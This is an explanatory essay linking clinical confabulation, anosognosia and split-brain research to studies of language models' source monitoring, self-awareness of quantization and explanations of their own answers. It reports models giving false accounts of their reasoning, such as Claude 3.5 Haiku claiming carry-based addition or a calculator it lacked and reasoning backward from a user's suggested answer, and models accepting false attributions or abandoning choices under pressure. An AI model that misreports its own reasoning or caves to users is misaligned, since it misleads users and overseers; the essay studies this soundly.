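The models were less accurate about the source of supplied words, often because they had miscopied them. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63% of the supplied words when it received all its instructions at once. The correct source of a miscopied word is unclear, because the model wrote that word itself. Spreading the steps over several messages reduced miscopying to 10%, but the model's accuracy about the source of supplied words fell to 48%, so miscopying was not its only problem.

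In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 word pairs before being asked where the words came from. Half the words were their own and half were supplied. Across 4,800 simulated conversations, the models correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones. In half of the conversations, they were also told after each response whether it was right.

| Condition | Supplied words identified | Own words identified | Average of the two |
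|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Much of the models' advantage for supplied words seems to come from a habit of answering "external". In the table, models without feedback called 76% of supplied words "external", but also 62% of their own words. One version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback. This habit is a simpler explanation than that of Ranjan and colleagues, who interpret the advantage as support for Johnson and Raye because a perceived item should have richer detail to identify it.

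A measure called *d*′ separates the ability to distinguish two things from a preference for one answer:

*d*′ = *z*(own words called "internal") − *z*(supplied words called "internal")

Here *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model labels both kinds of word "internal" equally often, *d*′ is 0, however often that is. Getting 84% of each kind right gives a *d*′ of about 2. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

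### What feedback changed

Feedback removed the average preference for "external" without making the models more accurate overall, but results varied widely around these averages. After 10 pairs with feedback, Gemma 3 12B had a *d*′ of −0.95, meaning it tended to call its own words "external" and supplied words "internal". A model with no information about the source would score about 0, so this one must have retained some information and applied it in reverse.

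Llama 3.3 improved after 10 pairs, with its *d*′ rising from 2.0 to 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen correct judgement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This happened because its confidence differed between its own words and supplied words. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to whether it was correct.

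Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying by 3.7 with 10 pairs, and longer lists made the problem worse. Correcting a model at every step may therefore introduce errors earlier, when the model reads its material.

### Comparison with the human bias

On similar word pairs, people do well above chance but still make many mistakes. They tend to make an externalising error, remembering a word they imagined as one they were shown. Models made the same kind of error after a delay, but in the first experiment they made only the opposite error, mistaking supplied words for their own. The direction of the error depends on how the conversation is arranged, so a match with people is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

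Related words also affect people and models differently, which counts against a shared mechanism. When people think of a closely related word themselves, it comes to mind easily and leaves few traces of mental effort, so they more easily mistake it for a word they were given. Relatedness hardly affected the models' judgements of whether a word had been supplied or generated. At an earlier stage, it made them slightly less likely to miscopy the second word of a pair.

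A person doing this task must rely on memory, but a model can use the text of the conversation as long as it is still in the context. The models copied the supplied words, so their replies contained both those words and the ones they had generated. To identify a word's source, they had to use the user's earlier message, where the second word was either present or blank.

Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have been missing from the model's input, and source monitoring could not have recovered them. Repeating the experiment with a long enough context would show how much this matters.

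Lists of word pairs are also far simpler than retrieved documents or reports from tools, and Ranjan and colleagues tested only two families of models, with one form of feedback. Llama 4, the largest model in that group, did about as well as much smaller ones on several measures, so size was a poor guide to performance. The results show that doing well in a single exchange doesn't guarantee doing well in a longer one, but they don't provide an error rate for the leading models of 2026.

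### Reality testing as a treatment

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a clinical trial of feedback with 20 confabulating patients. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks while the other ten waited for treatment. In each session, patients learned 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story or an animal to imagine. They recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one and who had provided it.

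The therapist then went through every error and showed the original material again. She also told patients to think before answering and said that "not answering is better than guessing".

| Average score | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
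| Errors about source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The treated patients gave more correct answers and made half as many errors about where the material came from. They left no more questions unanswered than before, so staying silent does not explain the improvement. Their learning and recall remained poor on standard tests. The researchers suggest that the late, deliberate check had survived the injury, but that patients seldom used it because no competing memory made them doubt a false one. Three weeks would be a short time to rebuild the check if the injury had destroyed it.

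This supports a two-stage theory over one in which the late check is simply broken. But the treatment exercised attention, memory and checking together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The trial was small, the therapist knew who was receiving treatment, and the patients waiting for treatment had no alternative therapy. The trial also excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, which ruled out most patients like Kopelman's patient C.

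Engineers' remedies are less closely connected to clinical research. De Boer and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, semantic entropy and document search "specific design strategies inspired by clinical reality testing". They give no example of a clinical finding that led to one of these methods, so "described in clinical terms" would be more accurate than "inspired".

The trial suggests a remedy that researchers could test in models. Ranjan and colleagues told models only whether they were right or wrong, and average accuracy stayed at about 57%. The therapist in the trial also showed patients the original material. In the word-pair task, researchers could show a model that misjudged a source the original message again, with the second word either present or blank, before giving it different pairs. If the clinical result carries over, the model should make fewer errors about the source of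 the new pairs.

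## Anosognosia and models' reports about their own condition

Anosognosia is unawareness of a deficit, such as paralysis or blindness, that results from brain damage. Patients with anosognosia are wrong about what they can do now, unlike patients who mistake an imagined past event for a real one. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for patients who did not notice that they could no longer move one side of their body. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Tokyo tested whether language models are similarly unaware of damage to themselves.

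### Paralysis and blindness that patients do not notice

*Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes LM, a 76-year-old woman with severe paralysis of her left side after a stroke in the right side of her brain. She claimed she could walk and clap her hands. She also reported washing and dressing herself and walking around the ward, none of which she had done.

Some patients believe they have moved when they have not. *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* (Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson, 2017) quotes a 1942 description of a patient who, when asked to lift both arms, raises only the healthy one but is convinced that he has raised both. In a group of 11 patients with recent strokes and a weak left arm, five made similar claims.

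Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend on how and when doctors ask. Bartolomeo and colleagues cite an analysis in which 54% of patients with paralysis from right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their paralysis, compared with 9% after left-hemisphere damage. The 9% may be too low, because doctors usually test awareness by interview and left-hemisphere damage often impairs language. Besharati and colleagues report 10–18% under a stricter definition that excludes patients who acknowledge the paralysis before a doctor demonstrates it.

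Most patients recover awareness. One study of 58 people with right-hemisphere damage found anosognosia in 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Sources differ on the study's figure for the third day, which Bartolomeo and colleagues give as 32% and Besharati and colleagues as 38%.

In Anton syndrome, a patient who is blind from damage to the brain's visual areas claims to see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with new bleeding at the back of the right hemisphere and older damage on the left. On arrival at the hospital, he could recognise objects only by touch. On the fifth day, he could give his name, the month and the hospital, and he maintained that he could see. When a doctor showed him scissors, he said he saw a white coat. He later misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had been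 right. By about a month after admission, his vision had partly returned and he acknowledged that it was poor. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium as a contributor.

The syndrome is rare. A 2024 review collected 72 cases, and *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* notes that most people with this kind of blindness do not deny it. Unawareness of partial vision loss is more common. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites three studies of people who had lost part of their field of view, in which 62%, 19% and 16% did not recognise the loss or did not complain of it.

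### Why a patient might not notice

When a healthy person decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts how the movement will look and feel and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. According to one theory of anosognosia, this comparison fails, and the patient experiences the intended movement as real.

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the theory in 2008, in an experiment that Besharati and colleagues summarise. They showed patients a realistic false hand in place of the paralysed one. On some trials, the patients intended to move the hand themselves, and on others they expected someone else to move it. When the hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to report that it had moved if they had intended to move it, so their intention seems to have outweighed what they saw.

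Another version of the theory holds that these patients never form the intention to move, so they have no prediction for the senses to contradict. A 2012 experiment by Garbarini and colleagues counts against this. They blindfolded three patients and asked them to draw lines with the healthy right hand and circles with the paralysed left hand. The lines became more oval, which suggests that the patients' brains were still planning the circles.

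A faulty comparison could explain why a patient misses one failed movement. It less easily explains why she stays convinced for weeks that her arm works, while doctors and relatives tell her otherwise. Two-factor accounts therefore add a failure to revise beliefs. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that her arm works, and a failed attempt to lift it is ten times as likely if it is paralysed as if it works. By Bayes's rule, her confidence should fall to about 50% after two failures and 1% after four. Even a strong prior cannot sustain the belief for long unless she gives the failures almost no weight as evidence.

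*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* proposes that patients with anosognosia have an abnormal balance between the precision of prior beliefs and that of sensory evidence. It introduces a task in which patients revise beliefs about their movements. The task was sensitive to anosognosia in 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes.

Beliefs about the future may be especially slow to change. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe AM, a 75-year-old woman who had come to accept her paralysis by five years after her stroke. When researchers asked her to imagine her life two years from then, she saw herself walking in a forest with her husband. But healthy people are also too optimistic about the future, so her answer may not be a remnant of anosognosia.

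A third theory attributes anosognosia to damaged connections. If the speech areas receive no information about the paralysed arm or the lost sight, they may produce an answer anyway. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan give this as one possible explanation in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (2009), which describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but answered quickly and incorrectly when asked about her doctor's tie.

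Recent work suggests that the damage extends beyond a single connection. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) proposes a disconnection with three parts. According to *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020), two studies of unawareness of paralysis found damage to several long-range pathways, although they inferred it from the location of the injury. The theories are compatible, because a broken connection could prevent the comparison or the revision of belief.

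Inattention to the left side of space, which is common after right-hemisphere damage, does not by itself explain anosognosia. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that only about half of patients with anosognosia show this inattention.

### A patient who watched herself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues played LM a 90-second video of herself answering questions about her paralysis. She immediately said that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of the paralysis a month later, when her score for depression was above average.

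Patients with anosognosia usually remain unaware of their paralysis even when a doctor moves the paralysed arm into clear view, so better visibility is unlikely to explain LM's recovery. The video showed her from the outside, and she watched it when she was not trying to move. If an intention to move normally overrides what a patient sees, removing that intention should help. Live footage from the same angle would have separated the effect of the viewpoint from that of the delay.

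*On-line anosognosia* (Shenker, Wylie and colleagues, 2004) describes a man who was unaware of his involuntary movements as they happened but noticed them on a delayed videotape. This is some evidence that the delay matters.

LM was only one patient, and many patients recover without treatment, although the timing of LM's recovery makes coincidence unlikely. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) reports dramatic improvements in two more patients after they watched themselves, but they did not automatically become aware of everything they could no longer do. Both also received emotional support. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* finds that video and training with errors are among the more promising treatments, though results vary widely across treatments.

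Patients may also know more than they report. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a woman who said she could move her left arm and leg, but burst into tears when asked to move them. Besharati and colleagues review a study of 12 patients with anosognosia, five of whom showed implicit awareness of their paralysis, meaning they responded to it in some way without acknowledging it. Maddula and colleagues' patient accepted help with her meals while denying that she had any trouble seeing.

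### Quantization as damage to a model

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, looked for the same gap between a deficit and a report of it in language models. They damaged the models by quantization, which stores a model's parameters, or weights, less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. A weight normally takes up 16 bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and four bits only 16. In the simplest method, the software rounds each weight *w* to the nearest step:

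rounded weight = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

Here *s* is the step size shared by a group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a 4-bit version might use steps of 0.1 and round a weight of 0.234 to 0.2. An 8-bit version could use steps of about 0.0055 and round it to 0.2315.

Izawa and colleagues made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using simple rounding and two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that use sample text when converting the weights. They asked each version whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

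The 8-bit models answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit models, such as Qwen3-8B, reported quantization more often, but others did not, and the results varied greatly with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to a general loss of ability, not to awareness.

They next tried an equivalent of LM's video by giving each model one of its own answers to a benchmark question before asking the same questions again. This brought no consistent improvement.

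Izawa and colleagues tested whether the models had any information to report by training linear probes to distinguish the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. When all three processed the same question, the probes identified the version almost perfectly from activity just after the first quantized layer. The researchers also trained probes on the original model's activity as it read answers written by each version. These probes were right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

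Training the original model to judge the text helped mainly when it could compare answers.

| Answers shown together | Chance | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 35–39% |
| Two | 50% | 58–64% |
| Three, one from each version | 33% | 61–63% |

With three answers to compare, the trained models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but often confused the other two.

### Training a model to report its condition

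Izawa and colleagues also trained models to answer from their internal activity. They trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on all three versions of a model. The versions received identical prompts, so only their internal activity could distinguish them. Within about 600 training steps, the models reported their number of bits correctly more than 90% of the time, and later reached 100%. As a control, Izawa and colleagues trained an adapter on three identical copies of the original model with different labels, and accuracy stayed at chance.

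The success did not carry over to new quantization methods. With an adapter trained only on GPTQ, 8-bit models made with AWQ or simple rounding all reported 16 bits. Accuracy fell sharply even when Izawa and colleagues kept GPTQ and changed only how many weights shared a step. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

After training, the models were also more likely to describe themselves as modified or quantized, including the 16-bit versions, which were neither. They had learned to match particular activity patterns to the labels "16-bit", "8-bit" and "4-bit", but not to recognise quantization in general.

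Doctors have a similar worry about patients. Besharati and colleagues cite a suggestion that some patients who seem to recover awareness have only learned the expected reply from hearing the same question many times. A clinician can check by asking about a task that nobody has mentioned, such as climbing stairs, or by watching whether the patient tries to stand. The new quantization methods served the same purpose for the models.

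### Does the comparison with anosognosia hold?

LM's recovery led Izawa and colleagues to expect that seeing its own text might help a model report quantization. It did not, but the experiment was not a fair test. The video gave LM plain evidence that her arm was paralysed, whereas a quantized model's answer contains almost no evidence of quantization, since even a trained probe could hardly detect it. A model that reads its own answer and still does not report quantization may therefore be responding sensibly to uninformative text.

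Many of the models also had little or no deficit to detect. On two general ability tests, the 8-bit versions scored within 0.6 points of the originals, except for Gemma-3-27B with AWQ, which lost 19 points on one and 23 on the other. An 8-bit model that reports no modification is wrong about how its weights are stored, but its report may still be accurate about its abilities.

The questions differ in the same way. Doctors asked LM whether she could move her arm. Asking a model how many bits its weights have is more like asking her which artery was blocked. A closer test would be to have the model predict its score on a set of problems before and after quantization. If the score fell sharply and the prediction did not, the model would have a deficit and be unaware of it. Qwen3-32B would be a good candidate, because 4-bit rounding reduced its score on one test from 69 to 26. Researchers could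 then show the model its wrong answers next to the correct ones, which would be much closer to LM's video.

The internal probes' success is less surprising than it sounds, because changing a model's weights changes its activity, and the probes had thousands of labelled examples from all three versions. A quantized model has no record of its activity before the change, like a person who can feel her arm but has never felt a healthy one. The probes therefore do not show that the model has knowledge it is failing to report.

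Izawa and colleagues accept that the mechanisms differ, because patients have lost a working monitor and models probably never developed one. They suggest teaching a model to remember the pattern of its unquantized activity and report departures from it, which they hope would also work with new methods. In one theory of anosognosia, patients can no longer properly compare what is expected with what happens, and the remembered pattern would give the model the expected half of that comparison. Izawa and colleagues have not yet tried this, and they did not test models larger than 32 billion parameters or let any model reason before answering.

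### Knowing about a defect without concern

Babinski also described patients who acknowledge their paralysis but do not seem to care, and called this anosodiaphoria. Bartolomeo and colleagues quote an account of a man who, when asked to move his paralysed limbs, replied, "I can almost do it, but it just won't come". He showed no anxiety about his recovery and made cheerful small talk with his doctors.

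In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, the psychiatrist Fukui (2026) sees something similar in language models. He planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In a contract, for example, one section capped a liability and a distant section removed the cap for data breaches. He had models review each document either alone or as a team of five agents. Each agent in a team read different sections, and their reviews were combined into one report. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning found 77% of the contradictions when working alone. As a team, it found 26%, and most other models did worse.

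Fukui also collected private notes from the agents during the task. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote in its notes that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", but the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Fukui argues that anosodiaphoria fits better than anosognosia because the agents had seen the defect but did not treat it as important.

But anosodiaphoria is indifference to one's own deficit, and the defect here was in the contract, not in the model. The notes also describe the contract as one-sided, which does not make it contradictory, since every clause could favour one party without any two conflicting. Each agent had only some of the sections, so a simpler explanation is that none of them had compared the conflicting clauses.

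The evidence of unconcern is also thin. It comes from a few transcripts, and Fukui could not measure how often the unconcern occurs. When he asked another model to identify reports that gave false reassurance, only 17–50% of its picks were correct, depending on the wording of the instructions. A search for reassuring phrases also failed because it could not separate false reassurance from ordinary agreement. Fukui presents anosodiaphoria as a description of behaviour, not a mechanism. The loss of detection is much better established. Fukui made an early mistake in labelling the agents' sections, but this did not cause the loss, since detection still fell from 88% to 15% when he corrected the labels for one model and two documents.

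A closer parallel would need a model that can identify its own weakness. Researchers could find a kind of calculation that a model usually gets wrong, confirm that it accurately predicts its low score, and then give it a calculator. If the model still answered without using the calculator or warning that it might be wrong, it would be failing to act on a deficit it could predict.

### Missing images and Anton syndrome

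Asadi and colleagues found models describing pictures that nobody had attached. These models look much more like the man who saw a white coat, since both give specific, confident answers without visual evidence. The disconnection theory suggests a shared mechanism, in which a system that produces language answers a question about sight without any visual input.

A patient whose speech areas have lost contact with the visual areas of the brain may have no sign that anything is missing. A language model, however, processes its whole input, which differs depending on whether it includes an image. The question can also mislead the model, because asking what is in a picture implies that there is one. The model's answer may reflect that false premise rather than any view about whether it can see.

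Ferreira and colleagues recommend assessing a patient's awareness of vision separately from vision itself, and researchers could do the same with models. Without attaching an image, they could ask one copy of a model whether an image is attached and another copy what the image shows. If the first copy says no and the second describes a picture, the model is accepting the question's premise. If the model claims to have an image, describes it and maintains the claim after a correction, it is behaving more like the man with the watch.

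Even then, the likeness would be only in behaviour. To show a similar mechanism, researchers would have to find a signal inside the model that normally detects a missing image and causes the model to report it, much as Claude's default refusal responds to unfamiliar names. Disabling that signal should make the model claim to see missing images without affecting its descriptions of real ones, and restoring it should end the false claims. If Ahmed and colleagues are right that models describe missing images because their training included no examples of this, there may be no such signal.

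## Split-brain patients and models' explanations of their own answers

Unlike patients with anosognosia, who are wrong about what they can do, split-brain patients can be wrong about why they did something, even when they know what they did. A chatbot may likewise explain a correct answer by describing steps it never took. Smith and colleagues go further and liken language models to the talking half of a brain whose other half no longer contributes.

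### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. A picture flashed briefly on the left reaches the right hemisphere, so a split-brain patient usually cannot name it.

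Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed two pictures to a patient at the same time. He then pointed with each hand to a card related to what he had seen.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture it received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand it mainly controls | Right | Left |
| Card that hand chose | Chicken | Shovel |
| Able to produce speech | Yes | No |

When the experimenters asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient answered that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. According to *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, both hemispheres could see all the cards. The left hemisphere therefore had information about the claw and the shovel but not the snow, and the patient's explanation connected the claw to the shovel.

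*A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes similar cases. Experimenters showed one patient's right hemisphere an instruction to stand up. He stood, and when they asked why, he said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. In another test, the right hemisphere received the word "smile" and the left the word "face". The patient drew a smiling face and explained it by asking, "Who wants a sad face around?" Both answers would sound reasonable to anyone who did not know what the right hemisphere had seen. The experimenters could tell that the answers were wrong because they had supplied the real cause.

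The right hemisphere can also answer questions, and its answers can differ from what the patient says aloud. In 1977 LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga showed questions to a patient's right hemisphere and had him spell the answers with Scrabble tiles. He correctly spelled his name, Paul, and his girlfriend's, Liz. For the job he wanted, he spelled "automobile race", although he routinely said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

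Gazzaniga inferred from such cases that the left hemisphere has an "interpreter", a system that produces causal explanations for whatever a person does or feels. He believes everyone has one and that it helps people feel unified. Another split-brain patient, whose left hand had given a thumbs-down to three pictures in a row, remarked, "Guess I'm antisocial." Bartolomeo and colleagues quote Gazzaniga's view that the interpreter is "only as good as the information it receives". If he is right, the claw patient would probably have mentioned the snow had his left hemisphere received information about it.

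### Few patients, and a disputed division

The evidence comes from a small group of patients whose operations differed. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some and also cut smaller connecting bundles in others. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review of the field's disagreements, reports that abilities also vary between patients and between tasks. Most patients cannot tell whether a picture on the left matches one on the right, but some can.

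Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients with a complete cut, confirmed by brain scans. As expected, neither could compare pictures shown on opposite sides, but both were fully aware when something appeared on either side. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can also indicate where it appeared, using either hand or speech. When patients in older studies said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it.

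Researchers are uncertain how information crosses between the hemispheres without the corpus callosum. Deeper connections survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Patients may also have learned to pass on information through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In one demonstration, a patient guessed aloud at a number shown to his right hemisphere, while his left hand pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower", until he got it right. He may have known the number and had trouble saying it, although the exchange looks like two minds in conversation.

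Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that automatic processes are split in these patients while conscious ones remain unified. de Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. The interpreter account does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that the system producing speech had no information about the snow scene. That could be true even if the patient knew that something had appeared on the left.

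The question may also have encouraged the answer. Asking "Why?" implies that the person has a reason, and a cooperative patient may offer a guess without believing it. Experimenters could reduce this pressure by first asking the patient whether he knew why his hand had chosen the shovel and telling him that "no" was an acceptable answer.

In experiments that Bartolomeo and colleagues review, some patients who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right hemisphere admitted that they didn't know why they had made a choice. Researchers showed patients two drawings of a house, identical except for flames on the left side of one. One woman could not tell the houses apart, but always chose to live in the one that was not burning, and said only that the choice was silly. In other studies, one patient explained the same choice by citing an extra fireplace, and another repeatedly chose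 the burning house for its extra space.

Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that such inventions arise when the left hemisphere tries to make sense of poor information from the damaged right one. If they are right, patients who confabulate should show poorer communication between the hemispheres than similar patients who don't, and their confabulations should fade as that communication recovers.

### Healthy people explain choices they never made

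People with an intact corpus callosum can also explain their own choices inaccurately. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences between the stockings that did not exist.

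In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose between photographs of faces and explain their choices, but sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers call this choice blindness.

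Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI-written answers and select the better one in each pair. Four times, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice.

| What people had chosen or endorsed | Swaps that went unreported |
|---|---|
| Faces | 87% |
| Moral and political positions | 50–67% |
| Answers written by AI | 91% |

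One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The substituted answer described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% measures how often people failed to object to a swap, and some of them may still have noticed it. A swap counted as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick afterwards despite never objecting during the task. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. People who noticed a swap may have suspected a technical fault, or not cared enough about the comparison to complain.

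Choice blindness can nonetheless have lasting effects. Wu cites studies in which people later favoured the faces they had wrongly accepted as their own choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

These experiments show that people can give false explanations without brain damage or a cut connection, which makes healthy people a better comparison for language models than split-brain patients are. They also show that testing a model's explanation requires independent evidence of what caused its answer.

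### Claude adds one way and describes another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, obtained such evidence by tracing activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which they also found the default refusal. When they gave it the sum 36 + 59, they found two routes working in parallel. One produced a rough total near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

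When a user asked how it had reached the answer, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum again within that conversation and found the same parallel routes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used. A model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written. But it has to learn to do arithmetic in a single step without such guidance, so training produces whatever internal method works. On this account, the explanation describes how people add, regardless of how the model does it.

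Haiku wrote "I added the ones", which is a false report of how it reached 95. A benchmark that graded only the sum would still count the exchange as a success. The reply could be defended as a demonstration that 95 is correct, which is often what users want when they ask how to get an answer.

Researchers could test the suggestion about imitation by training two copies of a small model on the same sums but different written explanations. One copy's explanations would describe carrying, and the other's would describe combining a rough total with a last digit. If the suggestion is right, each copy should describe the method in its training explanations, even if both add in the same way internally. The second copy might then describe its method correctly by accident, much as Henry might have guessed the right length for his marriage.

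Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases.

| Problem | Activity they found inside Haiku | Steps Haiku wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | It computed the square root of 64 | A matching calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423 | No sign of a calculation | It reported using a calculator, which it did not have |
| The same cosine, to be multiplied by 5, with a user suggesting 4 as the result | It worked back from 4 to 4/5 = 0.8 | A calculation that gave 0.8 as the cosine |

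The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 was fairly close, but Haiku had derived it from the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested result, Haiku's steps changed to reach the new one. A misleading suggestion for the square root produced some second-guessing, but Haiku still reached the right answer.

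Haiku's account of its work on the square root was accurate, so not all of its explanations are invented. But a reader cannot tell from the text alone which ones are.

These cases also do not show how common the inventions are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The method could have missed some calculation of the cosine, and it does not explain why Haiku used the suggested answer.

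### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also tested fifteen models for choice blindness. Each model chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In the next message, the user calmly said the model had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

When their reasons were still in the conversation, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 swaps. In the one it missed, it first dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same text as focused and clear after the user said it had chosen that answer.

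Wu then had the models give only a letter as their first reply. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution. Four became significantly worse, with DeepSeek-R1 accepting 51.7% of false attributions, up from 1.5%. One model improved. Wu infers that some models had been matching the user's claim against the wording of their earlier reply, while others went back to the answers they had compared.

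But DeepSeek-R1's choice was still in the conversation. If it had written "B" and the user said it had preferred A, the text contradicted the user. The claw patient had no such record of the snow scene. DeepSeek-R1's errors therefore look more like a failure to use available information, or a tendency to go along with the user, than a lack of access to it.

Wu's question was also leading. An obliging assistant asked what makes A stronger may argue for A, as a debater would, without accepting that it chose A earlier. In a separate condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it and urged the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable results, so models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice usually gave up the choice itself under slight pressure.

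The human and model figures are not directly comparable because the models could look back at their selection and people could not. A fairer comparison would either let people see a record of their choices or remove the first reply from the model's context. Removing the reply would deny the model access to its earlier choice, but a model that then accepted the user's claim would only be relying on the one source it had.

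### Explaining a choice that the software made

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests whether a model's "secret choice" exists before anyone asks about it. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options.

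A model's internal activity depends on its parameters and the text so far, and both were identical in every run up to the word "DONE". If one run later gives option 3 and another gives option 7, the difference must come from the random sampling of tokens after that point, so the runs could not have held different secret choices beforehand. A person who says "done" may well have a number in mind, because people's brains are not in identical states each time they play. A model that writes private reasoning first could also record a number there, but these models had no such record.

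Shkolnikov ran controls to show that the models could stick to a secret choice when they had one. When the text stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models later assigned about 99.9% probability to 8. When he let the software draw a choice and left it in the conversation, the models stuck with it in about 99% of cases, and their explanations supported whichever option the software drew. But when he supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models gave that reason.

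This experiment is the closest parallel to the chicken-claw experiment. Software outside the model makes the random draw, and the model receives only the result, just as the patient's left hemisphere could see the shovel but had no information about the snow. If a model gives ten options 10% each and the software draws 7, nothing inside the model explains why the result was 7 rather than 3, so any reason the model gives is invented. But if the model gives 7 a probability of 95%, most of the explanation is inside the model, and its account may be right.

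The draw can produce an answer that the model rated as less likely. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. When the software's settings left the false answer, "no", possible, the draw produced it about one time in five, including in cases where the model had given "yes" the higher probability. If a user then asks why the answer was "no", a truthful reply would have to mention the draw.

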